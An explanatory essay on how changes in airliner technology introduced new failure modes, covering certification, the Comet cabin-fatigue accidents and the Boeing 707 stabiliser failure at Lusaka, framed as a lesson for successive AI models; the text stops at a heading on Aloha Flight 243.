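# New failure modes when airliner technology changes, from the Comet to the 737 MAX, and what they imply for successive AI models

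## How airliners are approved and what counts as a new technology

The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. Manufacturers have changed the basic technology of airliners several times since then. Jet engines and higher cabin pressures let airliners carry passengers well above the altitudes of propeller airliners, swept wings let them fly faster, and from the 1980s the pilot's commands began to pass through computers before reaching the control surfaces. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but some of the worst accidents had causes not recorded in earlier ones. Each of these accidents revealed a new failure mode, which is a particular way that a part, a system or a crew working with a system can fail.

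AI developers also have reason to care how often new technology brings new failure modes and how many of them tests can find in advance. They now replace one model with the next every few months, and it is unclear how much anyone can infer about the new model from the record of the old one. Aviation has seventy years of experience with a slower version of this problem.

### Approving a design

Before airlines can carry passengers in a new design, a government authority has to approve it. That authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. The approval, called a type certificate, covers only the design. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is fit to fly.

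The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides certification into seven phases, from the first briefing to the approval of the factory. The core of the process is an agreement about rules and evidence. The FAA first sets the certification basis, which is the set of rules that the particular design must meet. The manufacturer then writes a plan for each rule, stating which test, analysis, inspection or simulation will show that the design complies. Prototypes follow, then ground and flight tests, and FAA staff check the findings for individual parts and the whole aircraft. For some systems, the evidence includes a calculation that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough.

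A new aircraft type takes five to nine years to certify, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification*, a page last updated in April 2020. The FAA delegates some of the checking, as US law allows, to qualified people and organisations outside the agency, including manufacturers' own employees. It says on the same page that it has never let companies certify their own aircraft. The FAA is an interested party on this point, since it published the statement while the Boeing 737 MAX was grounded after two crashes.

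In the US, a design must normally meet the requirements in force on the day the manufacturer applies for approval. *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), sets out this rule and keeps an application for an airliner valid for five years. EASA's *Aircraft certification* describes the same starting point for Europe. Many of these requirements were written because something went wrong, so they reflect what investigators have learned but are a poor guide to a technology that has not yet had time to fail.

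Regulators know this, and Part 21 contains a remedy. If the FAA finds that the existing rules do not adequately cover a "novel or unusual design feature", it writes a special condition, a requirement for that one design, meant to give the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. There is also a catch-all: before issuing the certificate the FAA must find that no feature of the aircraft makes it unsafe for its category. Both provisions lean on foresight. Somebody has to notice that a feature is new in a way that matters, and then has to understand its possible failures well enough to write a standard against them. (A manufacturer that changes an approved aircraft can often have the existing certificate amended, and needs a new one only if the FAA judges the change extensive enough.)

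After a design is approved, the manufacturer must still report certain failures, malfunctions and defects to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that they have occurred. These include engine failures, fires caused by a defective system and serious structural cracks. If the FAA concludes that an aircraft has an unsafe condition, and that others of the same design are likely to have or develop it, the agency issues an airworthiness directive, a legally enforceable order to inspect, repair, modify or restrict the aircraft. Under the eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives*, anyone who flies an aircraft without complying commits a separate violation on each flight. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the agency usually publishes a proposal before the final order. When an aircraft comes from abroad, the FAA often follows a foreign authority's judgement.

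### Investigating accidents

Most countries separate accident investigation from aircraft approval because the approval may have contributed to the accident. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. NTSB's *Media Resources* describes the board as independent of the Department of Transportation and the FAA, though the FAA is automatically a party to every aviation investigation.

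The international rules for accident investigation are in Annex 13 to the 1944 convention on civil aviation, issued by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. According to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, the country where the accident happened leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operate, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative. A preliminary report is due within 30 days, and ICAO encourages a public final report within twelve months. The sole aim is to prevent further accidents, and investigators do not apportion blame or liability. Indonesia and Ethiopia therefore led the investigations of the two 737 MAX crashes, and the United States took part as the country of design and manufacture. In March 2026 ICAO amended the annex because some governments had ended investigations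 early or handed them to other bodies, but the amendment does not apply until November 2028.

An investigating body finds causes and recommends changes, but it cannot order them. The NTSB has issued over 15,800 recommendations since 1967, across all kinds of transport, and according to its *Safety Recommendations*, closing one usually takes "several years". Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, has 90 days to answer each recommendation addressed to the Secretary. The Secretary may refuse to carry out a recommendation but must give reasons.

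How quickly a finding takes effect depends a good deal on the kind of rule it leads to. The NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* describes a quick case. After several small piston-engined aircraft crashed because a fibre gasket had failed and the engine had lost its oil, the FAA issued an airworthiness directive requiring the owners of about 6,300 aircraft to fit copper gaskets within 50 flight hours or at the next oil change, at a cost of roughly $250 each.

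American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York in November 2001, killing 265 people, after the pilot swung the rudder rapidly from side to side and the tail broke off. The NTSB recommended a change to the design standards, and in November 2022, 21 years after the crash, the FAA published a rule requiring airliners to withstand the loads from rapid reversals of the rudder pedals. The FAA also took years to act on cockpit voice recorders. The NTSB asked in 2018 for recorders that keep 25 hours of sound instead of two, and the FAA agreed in February 2026, but only for newly built aircraft. The FAA had earlier estimated that extending the requirement to airliners in service could affect about 13,500 of them.

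So a directive can apply to aircraft already in service within weeks, while a new design standard applies mostly to future aircraft. Regulators must identify a problem before they can issue either, and with a new technology they may not identify the first one until there has been an accident.

### Some terms of flight

Jet airliners cruise at around 10 to 12 kilometres, where the air is too thin to breathe. Compressed air keeps cabin pressure well above the pressure outside, and the difference pushes outward on the fuselage skin. Each flight normally pressurises and depressurises the cabin once, which counts as one cycle. Over thousands of cycles, cracks can grow under loads that are each too small to break the metal, a process called fatigue.

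A wing produces lift by turning the oncoming air downward. The angle between the wing and that air is called the angle of attack. Increasing it gives more lift, up to a critical angle. Beyond that angle, the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface, lift falls, and the wing stalls. This can happen at any speed, even with the engines running normally, but slow flight brings an aircraft closer to a stall because the wing needs a larger angle to carry the same weight.

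Near the speed of sound, shock waves form over the wing and drag rises steeply. Designers sweep the wings backward to delay this, which lets a jet cruise faster. But at low speed, a swept wing gives less lift and can behave badly close to the stall.

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at the tail that keeps the nose from pitching up or down. The pilot controls pitch with the elevators, which are hinged surfaces along its rear edge. On most jet airliners the whole stabiliser can also tilt, and pilots adjust this tilt, called trim, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the controls. Because the stabiliser is much larger than the elevators, the elevators may be unable to counteract a badly wrong trim setting. Losing the trim mechanism altogether can be just as dangerous. The NTSB found that in September 2022 a missing lock ring let the trim actuator of a small DHC-3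 Otter seaplane come apart in cruise. The nose dropped abruptly, and all ten people aboard died.

An autopilot moves the controls to hold a height, heading or path the crew has selected, and an autothrottle does the same for speed or engine power. In older airliners the pilot's controls act on the control surfaces through cables and hydraulics, whereas in a fly-by-wire aircraft computers turn the pilot's inputs into movements of the surfaces. Engineers can program these computers to stop the aircraft from leaving its safe range of speed, attitude and angle of attack, which is called envelope protection. This protection works only while the computers receive usable sensor data.

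### Four generations of jet airliner

A technology generation is a group of airliners that share a basic technology. The most widely used division is by the manufacturer Airbus, which counts four generations in *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958–2025*.

| Generation | Entry into service | What defines it, according to Airbus | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges in the cockpit, early automatic flight systems | Comet, Caravelle, Boeing 707, DC-8 |
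| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and autothrottles | Boeing 727, early 737 and 747, DC-10, A300 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, computers for navigation, warnings of approaching terrain | Boeing 757 and 767, A310, MD-11, later 737s including the MAX |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with envelope protection | A320, A330, A350, Boeing 777 and 787 |

Airbus drew up this scheme to show how its newer technology lowered accident rates, and Airbus aircraft made 79% of the fourth generation's flights in 2025. That is no reason to reject the scheme, and its entry years are useful. But it sorts aircraft by cockpit and control system, so it misses other changes that can cause new failure modes. The definition of the first generation doesn't mention jet engines, high-altitude cabins or swept wings, which were the bigger innovations of the 1950s. The accident count starts in 1958, so it leaves out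 the Comet's early accidents.

Airbus puts the first versions of the 737 in the second generation and all the later ones in the third. The MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017, therefore shares a generation with aircraft from the early 1980s. Nobody going by the generation alone would look for a new failure mode in it. In a search for such failures, even one function in one system can count as a new technology if it can do something to the aircraft that earlier versions could not.

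### What "outside prior accident experience" can mean

People say of very different accidents that nothing like them had happened before. The phrase has at least three meanings.

- **The physics was poorly understood.** The Comet's pressure cabin broke up from fatigue after far fewer flights than the manufacturer's tests had led engineers to expect.
- **The physics was known, but nobody expected it in this design.** In 1963 a prototype of the BAC One-Eleven, a jet with its stabiliser on top of the fin, crashed on a test flight when the wake of the stalled wing robbed the tail of its effect.
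- **Every part worked as specified, but the combination with the crew was new.** In 1992 an A320 flew into high ground near Strasbourg, probably because the pilots had entered a descent angle while the autopilot was set to take the figure as a rate of descent.

The difference matters because each kind calls for different prevention. Where the physics is poorly understood, passing a test can mislead, because the people who designed the test share the gap in knowledge. Where the physics is known, someone could have given a warning, perhaps a military test pilot or an engineer at another firm, and a special condition might have dealt with the problem. Component tests, however many are run, can miss problems that arise from an unfamiliar combination of crew and machine. Such problems may also fall outside the manufacturer's reporting duty described above. The eCFR list covers failures, malfunctions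 and defects, and exempts those the manufacturer attributes to improper use. It does not include a crew misreading a system that works properly, though airlines and pilots have other ways to report such an event.

Real accidents do not always fit under one heading. Engineers knew how to calculate the load on a tail fin, but the design standards did not require them to allow for rapid pedal reversals like those the pilot made on Flight 587. The accident was partly a case of unexpected physics and partly one of a new combination with the crew.

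After a crash, it is also convenient for a manufacturer or regulator to say that nobody could have known, and this is sometimes false. Each case from the Comet to the 737 MAX therefore has to be tested against all three meanings, and against the possibility that there was a warning and the people responsible did not act on it.

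## The Comet's pressure cabin: fatigue that the tests did not show

Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean early in 1954. The first, registered G-ALYP, left Rome for London on 10 January with 29 passengers and six crew. Twenty minutes later, at about 27,000 feet, a radio message from the crew stopped in mid-sentence and the aircraft fell into the sea off Elba. The second, G-ALYY, left Rome for Cairo on 8 April with 14 passengers and seven crew, and crashed near Naples towards the end of its climb to 35,000 feet. Nobody survived either accident. G-ALYP, which had flown the Comet's first passenger service in May 1952, had made only 1,290 pressurised flights, and G-ALYY had made 900.

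The main source on both accidents is the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). Lord Cohen, a judge, led the inquiry with three technical assessors. They relied heavily on an investigation by the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), the government's aviation research centre at Farnborough.

### A return to service with no known cause

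BOAC, the British state airline that owned both aircraft, stopped its Comet passenger flights after the crash off Elba. A committee from the airline, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which examined British airliner designs for the government, then reviewed the possible causes. They considered vibrating control surfaces, violent gusts, faults in the controls, wing fatigue, a failed window panel and an engine fire, and thought fire the most likely. They took wing fatigue seriously because the first prototype had recently developed cracks near the wheel wells during tests at Farnborough. Nobody suspected the main structure of the cabin. De Havilland had pressurised a test section about 18,000 times before it cracked, and its engineers thought this ruled out fatigue there as a cause.

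Engineers reinforced 60 suspect structural parts, according to the Failure Knowledge Database, a Japanese collection of engineering accidents. They also put steel plate around the turbines in case a blade broke off, although engines of this type had no record of blade failures. On 5 March the Air Safety Board, which advised the minister, acknowledged that nobody had found the cause, but it saw no reason to restrict the aircraft. Passenger flights resumed on 23 March, and G-ALYY crashed sixteen days later.

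Cohen blamed nobody for this decision. At the time, neither Britain nor other countries usually grounded a whole type after one unexplained accident, and the experts had dealt with every danger they could think of. That is a fair defence of the people involved, but their method depended on a complete list of possible causes, and de Havilland's test had led everyone to leave out fatigue, the real cause.

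### The stress in the skin

Air pressure in a cabin tends to split the fuselage lengthwise. Imagine slicing a one-inch length of fuselage in half, from top to bottom. The pressure pushes the halves apart with a force of p × 2r, where p is the pressure difference and r the radius. Two strips of skin, each of thickness t, have to hold the halves together. Dividing the force by the area of metal gives the hoop stress:

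hoop stress = p × r / t

The Comet flew with a pressure difference of about 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi), roughly 50% more than was usual at the time. Engineers called this working pressure P. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962), which describes later tests on another Comet, gives the fuselage dimensions. The fuselage was 10 feet 3 inches across, so its radius r was 61.5 inches. The skin was 0.036 inches thick along the sides, where the windows were, and 0.028 inches elsewhere.

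The calculated stress is 8.25 × 61.5 / 0.036, or about 14,100 psi, in the sides and about 18,100 psi in the thinner skin of the roof. Both figures are a little high because the ring-shaped frames inside the fuselage carried some of the load. The alloy broke at about 65,000 psi, so a plain cylinder of this skin would have had a large margin of strength.

The skin cannot carry load across a window opening, so the load goes around it and concentrates at the corners.

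| Place | Stress at working pressure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Side skin away from openings | about 14,100 psi | Hoop-stress formula |
| Skin near a window corner, averaged over two or three inches | 28,000 psi | De Havilland's design calculation |
| Edge of the skin at a window corner | 43,000 psi | RAE estimate from strain gauges, after the accidents |
| The same point, with other known flight loads added | 45,700 psi | RAE estimate |

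The last figure is about 70% of the breaking strength. The assessors warned against comparing 28,000 with 45,700 directly. The first is an average over a strip of skin and the second is the peak at a single point, so the difference does not necessarily mean that de Havilland miscalculated. Fatigue depends on the peak, which de Havilland had not tried to calculate because it did not trust any method of doing so and preferred to test.

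In the tests by Atkinson and colleagues, every crack started at a rivet hole near a corner rather than at the edge of the opening. The stress at the outer row of rivets was perhaps half that at the edge, but a sharp-edged countersunk hole could triple it locally. The rivets held the reinforcement around the opening, so reinforcing the corner also created places for cracks to start.

### What de Havilland tested

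Engineers knew about metal fatigue long before the Comet. *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, traces the first article on it to 1837. Around 1950, the wings of some transport aircraft had failed unexpectedly early under repeated gusts, and designers had begun to test wings for fatigue. Metal fatigue in an airliner was also the subject of a film, *No Highway*. In a statement on the Comet investigation, preserved by Learning on Screen's newsreel database, the RAE assumed that most of its audience had seen the film.

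Designers did not yet apply what they knew about fatigue to cabins. Gusts bend a wing many times in one flight, whereas the cabin normally goes through one pressure cycle. De Havilland believed that a cabin able to survive twice its working pressure undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service. The Air Registration Board and other experts agreed.

British rules at the time required a cabin to show no permanent deformation at one and a third times P, and to have a design strength of 2P. De Havilland designed for two and a half times P and tested to 2P. It built two sections of cabin for the purpose. The front one, 26 feet long with typical windows, a door and hatches, went through the following:

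1. During development, engineers loaded it about 30 times to pressures between P and 2P. Their main worry was a sudden failure of a window, door or hatch.
2. They also pressurised it 2,000 times to slightly more than P, to check that it was sound as a pressure vessel. They did not intend this as a fatigue test.
3. In the summer of 1953, with Comets already in service, they applied roughly the working pressure another 16,000 times. The skin finally cracked at the corner of a window, starting from a small defect.

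New thinking about fatigue prompted the third step. In mid-1952, military and civil authorities began to question whether static strength was enough. In June 1953, the Air Registration Board proposed a test of 15,000 loadings at somewhat above the working pressure. The extra pressure allowed for differences in how long cabins of the same design last. De Havilland applied more loadings than the Board had proposed, but without the extra pressure.

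The result still looked reassuring, because the section had lasted for some 18,000 cycles and the company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 pressurised flights over ten years. By July 1953 no Comet in service had made more than about 800 flights.

Static tests on finished aircraft gave no warning either. In November 1953, G-ALYP passed a test at 11 psi, a third above working pressure. It broke up two months later. G-ALYY passed the same test in February 1954, less than eight weeks before the Naples accident.

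### How the overload made the test section last longer

After the accidents, de Havilland at first refused to believe that the stress at the window corners was as high as 43,000 psi. It argued, with good reason, that doubling the pressure to 2P would have doubled the stress to 86,000 psi, well above the strength of the alloy, and the test section should have torn open.

The metal didn't tear, because aluminium alloy stretches before it breaks. Below a certain stress it is elastic and springs back when the load comes off. Above that stress it yields and stays slightly longer. At 2P the small areas at the corners yielded while most of the skin around them remained elastic. When the pressure fell, the surrounding skin returned to its original size and squeezed the stretched metal at the corners.

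Those corners were therefore already in compression when the cabin was next pressurised. Suppose, using invented figures, that the compression was 20,000 psi and working pressure added 43,000 psi of tension. The tension at the corner would then peak at 23,000 psi. The stress still changes by the same amount on every flight, but the tension that opens cracks is much lower, so the metal lasts longer.

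Production Comets were never pressurised to 2P, so they did not get this benefit. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, an account of the accidents for engineers, calls the process cold-working. In the FAA's view, the significant mistake was running the fatigue test on a fuselage section that had already been through the overload test.

The assessors thought the stretching was at least part of the explanation, though they had no direct proof. They could not be sure how often it had happened. One passage of the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report gives about 30 loadings above P, and another gives two at 2P and nearly twenty at lower pressures. The test section also differed from a complete cabin. It had fewer windows, and De Havilland had closed its open end with a stiff bulkhead quite near the windows that mattered. The assessors could not say whether the bulkhead made the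 section stronger or weaker.

R. H. T. Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, told the inquiry that he had known earlier loading could lengthen the life of the section, but had judged the margin large enough anyway. Cohen found this reasonable given what was known at the time. In one respect it was, because 18,000 cycles was more than twenty times what any Comet had flown. But that margin came from the test itself, and if the overload had lengthened the specimen's life by an unknown factor, nobody could tell how much margin an aircraft in service had.

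So "poorly understood physics" only partly describes the Comet's failure. Engineers knew about fatigue, and some knew that an overload could delay it. But they underestimated how long that delay could be in a part where they had also underestimated the local stress.

### The water tank at Farnborough

After Naples the government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness, and Sir Arnold Hall, the RAE's director, took charge of the investigation. The two accidents had happened at a similar point in the climb, and the modifications after Elba seemed to rule out many other causes. On 18 April Hall decided to test a whole cabin under repeated loads.

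His staff used G-ALYU, a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. They built a tank around it, filled both tank and cabin with water, and pumped more water into the cabin to raise the pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a cabin that splits under water pressure suffers little further damage. With air, the burst would have been equivalent to a 500-pound bomb and would have destroyed the evidence of where it began. Hydraulic rams bent the wings to imitate gusts. According to a newsreel commentary, also held by Learning on Screen, the test compressed three hours of flying into five minutes.

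The tests began in early June. Later that month, after the equivalent of 1,830 more flights, the cabin split from the corner of an escape hatch in its side. The inquiry's report gives the total as 3,060 cycles in its text and 3,057 in its photograph captions. The cabin split during one of the periodic proving tests at 11 psi, but algae in the water had already discoloured the fracture, which showed that the crack had been open for several cycles. The investigators thought a few more ordinary flights would have had the same result.

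That showed that fatigue could destroy a Comet's cabin early in its life. The evidence that it had destroyed G-ALYP came from the wreckage. Paint marks and scratches on the wing matched pieces of the cabin wall, so the cabin had burst while the wing was still whole. The RAE reasoned that some panels must have blown clear and landed further back along the flight path, and moved the search there. In August an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof with two openings for the aerials of the automatic direction finder, a radio navigation aid. The first fracture ran through the corners of these openings, and experts found signs of fatigue at a bolt hole beside one of them.

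Nobody could do the same for G-ALYY, which lay in about 1,000 metres of water. Searchers recovered bodies, seats and a little floating wreckage. Cohen concluded only that it was "at least possible" that the cause was the same as at Elba. Later accounts often describe both accidents as proven fatigue failures, but the direct evidence comes only from Elba.

### Why one cabin lasted three times as long as another

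G-ALYU survived 3,060 cycles in the tank test, but the two Comets lost in the accidents failed after 1,290 and 900. The RAE attributed the difference to scatter, the large variation in fatigue life between structures built to the same drawings. Sheet metal varies slightly in thickness and some rivet holes are rougher than others, and at high stress such details matter a great deal. Experience suggested that the longest-lived structure might last at least nine times as long as the shortest-lived, and the three Comets differed by a factor of only 3.4.

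De Havilland's test section lasted twenty times as long as G-ALYY. This difference is well outside the usual range, which is another reason to think the section was no longer comparable with the cabins in service.

Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was not fully convinced that fatigue was the cause. He argued that if the average life was about 3,000 flights, two failures at around 1,000 would be very unlikely. His objection was reasonable, but a single test cannot show whether the specimen was average, weak or strong. Tye could not suggest another cause, and he agreed that fatigue was the most probable one if investigators had confidently ruled out the others.

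The tank test also left out some of the stresses on a real aircraft, including engine vibration and the loads of take-off and landing. P. B. Walker, who headed the RAE's structures department, suggested that 3,060 cycles in the tank might correspond to about 2,500 flights in service.

Later evidence is mixed on how surprising the two early failures were. Atkinson and colleagues put G-ALYR in a tank and pressurised the cabin without bending the wings. They saw the first crack at 5,248 cycles, and at 6,042 they had to make the first repair to prevent an imminent rupture. Taken alone, this result makes the early failures look even more surprising. But cracks grew about four times as fast in G-ALYU, where the RAE had also loaded the wings, which suggests that ordinary flight shortened a cabin's life considerably. Atkinson and colleagues thought they had too little data for reliable analysis.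 The wreckage is therefore stronger evidence of fatigue at Elba than the cycle counts are.

The same tests showed that inspection would have given little protection. Even with the paint removed and engineers watching the right corners, the RAE could not readily find cracks shorter than about a quarter of an inch. By the time a crack reached that length, about 90% of the cabin's life had gone. Several cracks became dangerous at about three inches, and one grew two inches in a single cycle.

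### The "square windows"

The Comet G-ALYP broke first at the aerial openings in its roof and G-ALYU at an escape hatch, while nobody knows where the failure of G-ALYY began. In *Readers letters*, published by Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers (IMechE), a former junior member of the RAE's structures department also remembered a cut-out in the roof, though he took it for an astrodome, a dome for sighting the stars. Popular accounts usually say instead that the Comet crashed because its passenger windows were square, and the FAA gives a milder version in which "squarish" windows concentrated the stress. Aerossurance lists the story among the common misconceptions about the Comet, and it is right about the accidents themselves.

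The passenger windows also cracked. De Havilland's test section had failed at one in 1953, G-ALYU already had cracks at several when its hatch gave way, and nine windows cracked in G-ALYR. The window corners were rounded rather than sharply square, with a radius of three inches, compared with four inches for the escape hatches. The smaller radius probably helps to explain why the measured stress was about 20% higher at the windows than at the hatches.

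In G-ALYR the measured stress was lower at the aerial openings than at the windows, and no fatigue cracks appeared at the aerial openings. The comparison is rough because the gauges sat on a reinforcing plate, not on the skin. Yet G-ALYP failed at an aerial opening. An unlucky local detail may explain this. At one corner of the opening, the builders had accidentally cracked a reinforcing plate and drilled the end of the crack to stop it spreading, though Cohen thought the failure more likely started at the bolt hole at the opposite corner. Drilling the crack was normal practice and would have been acceptable if the stresses had been as low as de Havilland believed.

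Cohen blamed the stresses around all the cabin's openings, not just the shape of the windows. These stresses were too high for a long service life, so small flaws that would have been harmless elsewhere could start a fatal crack.

### Whether Calcutta belongs with the others

On 2 May 1953, eight months before the Elba accident, another Comet, G-ALYV, took off from Calcutta into a severe thunderstorm and broke up six minutes later while climbing to 7,500 feet. All 43 people aboard died. If its cabin failed from fatigue, this accident was an early warning of the problem.

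The Indian court of inquiry blamed the storm, finding that either the gusts or the pilot's efforts to control the aircraft had overstressed the structure. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, examination of the wreckage at the site had shown no defective material or faulty workmanship. But the court also asked for a fuller examination to find which part had failed first. The Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE) had the wreckage laid out in a hangar by 20 January 1954, according to its programme for a press visit (RAE, 1954).

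Officials were less certain than the formal finding suggests. When the Air Safety Board recommended the return to service in March 1954, it thought a sufficiently violent gust would fully explain the Calcutta accident, but it could not rule out a cause common to Calcutta and Elba. Cohen later saw no sufficient reason to doubt the Indian court's finding. The FAA inconsistently states that the official cause has always been the storm, but elsewhere groups G-ALYV, the Calcutta aircraft, with those that suffered fatigue at the window corners.

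The Calcutta accident happened at 7,500 feet, which makes cabin fatigue a less likely cause. The outside air at that height is only about 3.6 psi below sea-level pressure, so the cabin can hardly have reached half its working pressure. The Elba and Naples accidents happened much higher, where the load on the skin was far greater. A crack could still have weakened the fuselage before the storm struck, and the RAE found that the Comet's wing also had rather low resistance to fatigue. But the storm at Calcutta was violent, with nothing like it at Elba or Naples. On this evidence, Calcutta should not be counted as a cabin-fatigue accident.

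### A cabin that nobody has tested before

The authorities began to change the tests before the inquiry finished. In November 1954 the government's counsel told the court that the Air Registration Board would require tank tests of complete cabins and at least two test airframes of each new design, one for static strength and one for fatigue. When an MP asked in February 1955 whether pressurised aircraft would now have to pass a tank test, the minister said that, generally speaking, they would (Hansard, 1955). De Havilland promised thicker skin and redesigned openings to lower the stress enough that a small flaw would no longer be dangerous. The rebuilt airliner, the Comet 4, entered service in October 1958.

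Britain wrote the main lesson into its airworthiness requirements on 1 July 1956, when it required fatigue tests to use "a complete pressure cabin which has not been used previously for strength test work". This ruled out sections closed off with a bulkhead and specimens that an earlier overload had made more durable than the aircraft they represented. The rule could not remove scatter in fatigue life, because testing one cabin gives only one result from a wide range. Designers also had to decide how an airliner should survive a crack that the test had not predicted.

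## What replaced the Comet's design rules, and how the replacements failed

De Havilland had designed the Comet using the safe-life method. Engineers estimate how long each critical part will last without dangerous cracks, and airlines repair or replace it before then. According to the FAA, the 10,000 flights expected of the Comet were a safe life.

Boeing and other manufacturers of the next jets chose fail-safe design instead. Designers accept that a part may crack without warning, so they add other parts to carry its load, or reinforcing strips to stop the crack. According to *Aircraft Accident Report No. 9/78* (Wilkinson, 1979), the American and British rules that applied to the Boeing 707 let a manufacturer choose between the two methods and did not require a fatigue test. Manufacturers and airlines argued that a fail-safe aircraft needed no fixed retirement age, because inspections and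 reports from service would expose any problem in time.

This was a sensible choice after the Comet, because nobody had to predict when the first crack would appear. But engineers still had to know where the load would go after a part broke, and somebody had to find the break before the remaining parts failed too.

### The 707 at Lusaka

On 14 May 1977, a Boeing 707 freighter operated by the British airline Dan-Air was approaching Lusaka, Zambia, in good weather. About 25 seconds after the crew selected full landing flap, the right half of the horizontal stabiliser broke off. The other half twisted in its mountings, the nose dropped past the vertical, and the aircraft hit the ground about five seconds after the break. All six people aboard died. The aircraft was 14 years old and had made 16,723 landings.

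A stabiliser gets much of its strength from spars, which are beams running from root to tip. Each spar has two thick metal strips called chords, one along the top edge and one along the bottom, joined by a thin plate called the web. On the approach, air pushes the stabiliser down and stretches the top chord. At Lusaka the top chord of the rear spar had already broken from fatigue, 36 centimetres from the root attachment.

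Boeing had tested the stabiliser of the first 707s thoroughly. Its rear spar cracked only after 240,000 simulated flights. In another test, engineers broke the top chord's attachment pin under load, and the front spar carried the load as intended. The later 707-300 had a larger stabiliser, so Boeing added a third chord halfway up the rear spar. Bending puts almost no load on metal at that height, and the new chord's pin fitted loosely, so the chord would stay free of fatigue until it was needed. Boeing did no fatigue tests on this design.

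Flight tests then showed that the larger stabiliser twisted too easily. Boeing stiffened it, partly by replacing the light alloy of the inner top skin with stainless steel. Its engineers checked that the change had not reduced static strength, but did not realise how much it had reduced resistance to fatigue. The stiffer skin carried more load and passed it through the fasteners into the top chord. On the Lusaka aircraft, a crack started at the eleventh fastener hole. Wilkinson estimated that it grew for about 7,200 flights before the chord broke, so it would have started after about 9,400 flights.

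### Why the third chord did not hold

The designers thought the most dangerous place for the top chord to break was at its attachment to the fuselage, and they built the spar to survive a break there. For a break further out, they assumed the load would pass into the centre chord and follow it to the root. They treated the stub of top chord between the break and the root as carrying no load.

In fact the stub was very stiff, partly because of the heavy plates that Boeing had fitted to help the centre chord take over. Load passed from the broken chord down into the centre chord, and much of it then went back up through the web into the stub. Measurements after the accident showed that about 30% of the bending load left through the top chord's attachment. This load pulled across the grain of the centre chord, the direction in which the metal was weaker. It tore away the centre chord's upper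 flange, and the crack then turned down through the rest of the chord.

Boeing reproduced the failure with stabilisers from retired 707s. When engineers removed the top attachment pin, much as in the case analysed for certification, the structure took the test load without damage. When they then cut the top chord where it had broken at Lusaka, the web tore, and in the last test the whole spar broke at a load about 35% above the steady load of a normal approach. Wilkinson calculated that raising the elevators during the approach could have pushed the load up to 25% above the breaking point. He concluded that the weakness was in the design rather than in this one aircraft.

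He also thought the designers had drawn the wrong conclusions from the older stabiliser. The two stabilisers were similar while intact but behaved quite differently once the top chord had broken. He recommended that whenever a design has changed significantly, authorities check whether the original data still apply.

### A crack that inspectors could not see

A structure with one spare load path is no longer fail-safe once a load path breaks and the spare carries its load. As Wilkinson pointed out, the remaining parts then have a safe life, and inspectors must find the break before that life ends.

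Boeing recommended an external check of the stabiliser every 1,800 flight hours and allowed 24 minutes for each side, including the brushes, seals and drain holes. Inspectors could hardly have seen a crack that went only partway through the chord, even with a dye that makes cracks more visible. They could reasonably expect to see it once the chord had broken completely, but the spar then lasted at most about 100 flights. The last such check was 176 landings before the accident, so the chord had not yet broken completely.

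After the accident, airlines inspected the 521 aircraft then flying with this stabiliser and found cracks in the rear spars of 38, four of which needed a new chord.

### Damage tolerance and the inspection interval

In 1978 the FAA added damage-tolerance requirements to its fatigue rule. Engineers now had to assume that a flaw already existed, calculate how fast it would grow, and schedule inspections to catch it before the structure became too weak. The calculation uses fracture mechanics, the theory of how cracks grow under load.

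In its simplest form, the interval between inspections is

interval = flights from detectable crack to critical crack / number of chances wanted to find it

The Lusaka accident shows why the inspection method matters. In the months before it, the aircraft flew 662 hours and made 176 landings, or about 3.8 hours per flight, so a check every 1,800 hours came about once every 480 flights. The broken chord was visible for at most 100 flights, so such a check had at best about a one-in-five chance of falling within that period. To give inspectors two opportunities to see the break, the airline would have had to check every 50 flights, or about every 190 hours.

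An eddy-current instrument detects cracks by their effect on small electric currents in the metal. If it could find the crack as soon as it reached the exposed top of the chord, inspectors would have had about 3,500 flights to detect it before it crossed that surface. Checking every 1,750 flights, or about 6,600 hours, would have given them two chances. They could therefore have checked less often than Boeing's schedule and still had far more protection.

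These growth figures come from the wreckage. Before the accident, Boeing's fatigue analysis left out the shaking of the stabiliser when the speed brakes opened after landing. Flight tests showed that the stabiliser shook about five times a second, with loads reaching 80% of the highest load on a typical flight. A damage-tolerance calculation based on the same analysis would have underestimated how fast the crack grew and made the inspection interval too long.

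Manufacturers can check such calculations by cutting small slots into a test specimen and watching whether they grow. *Some Observations to Recent Full Scale Fatigue Tests* (Yiu, Bulmer and Webb, 2023) describes this practice at GKN Aerospace, an aircraft parts maker. It also reports a natural crack that inspectors had measured with dye as 5 by 3 millimetres. When the test restarted, gauges at the ends of the crack indicated that it was closer to 6.1 by 4. Growth predictions start from the measured size, so an error in that measurement carries through to the inspection interval.

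### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

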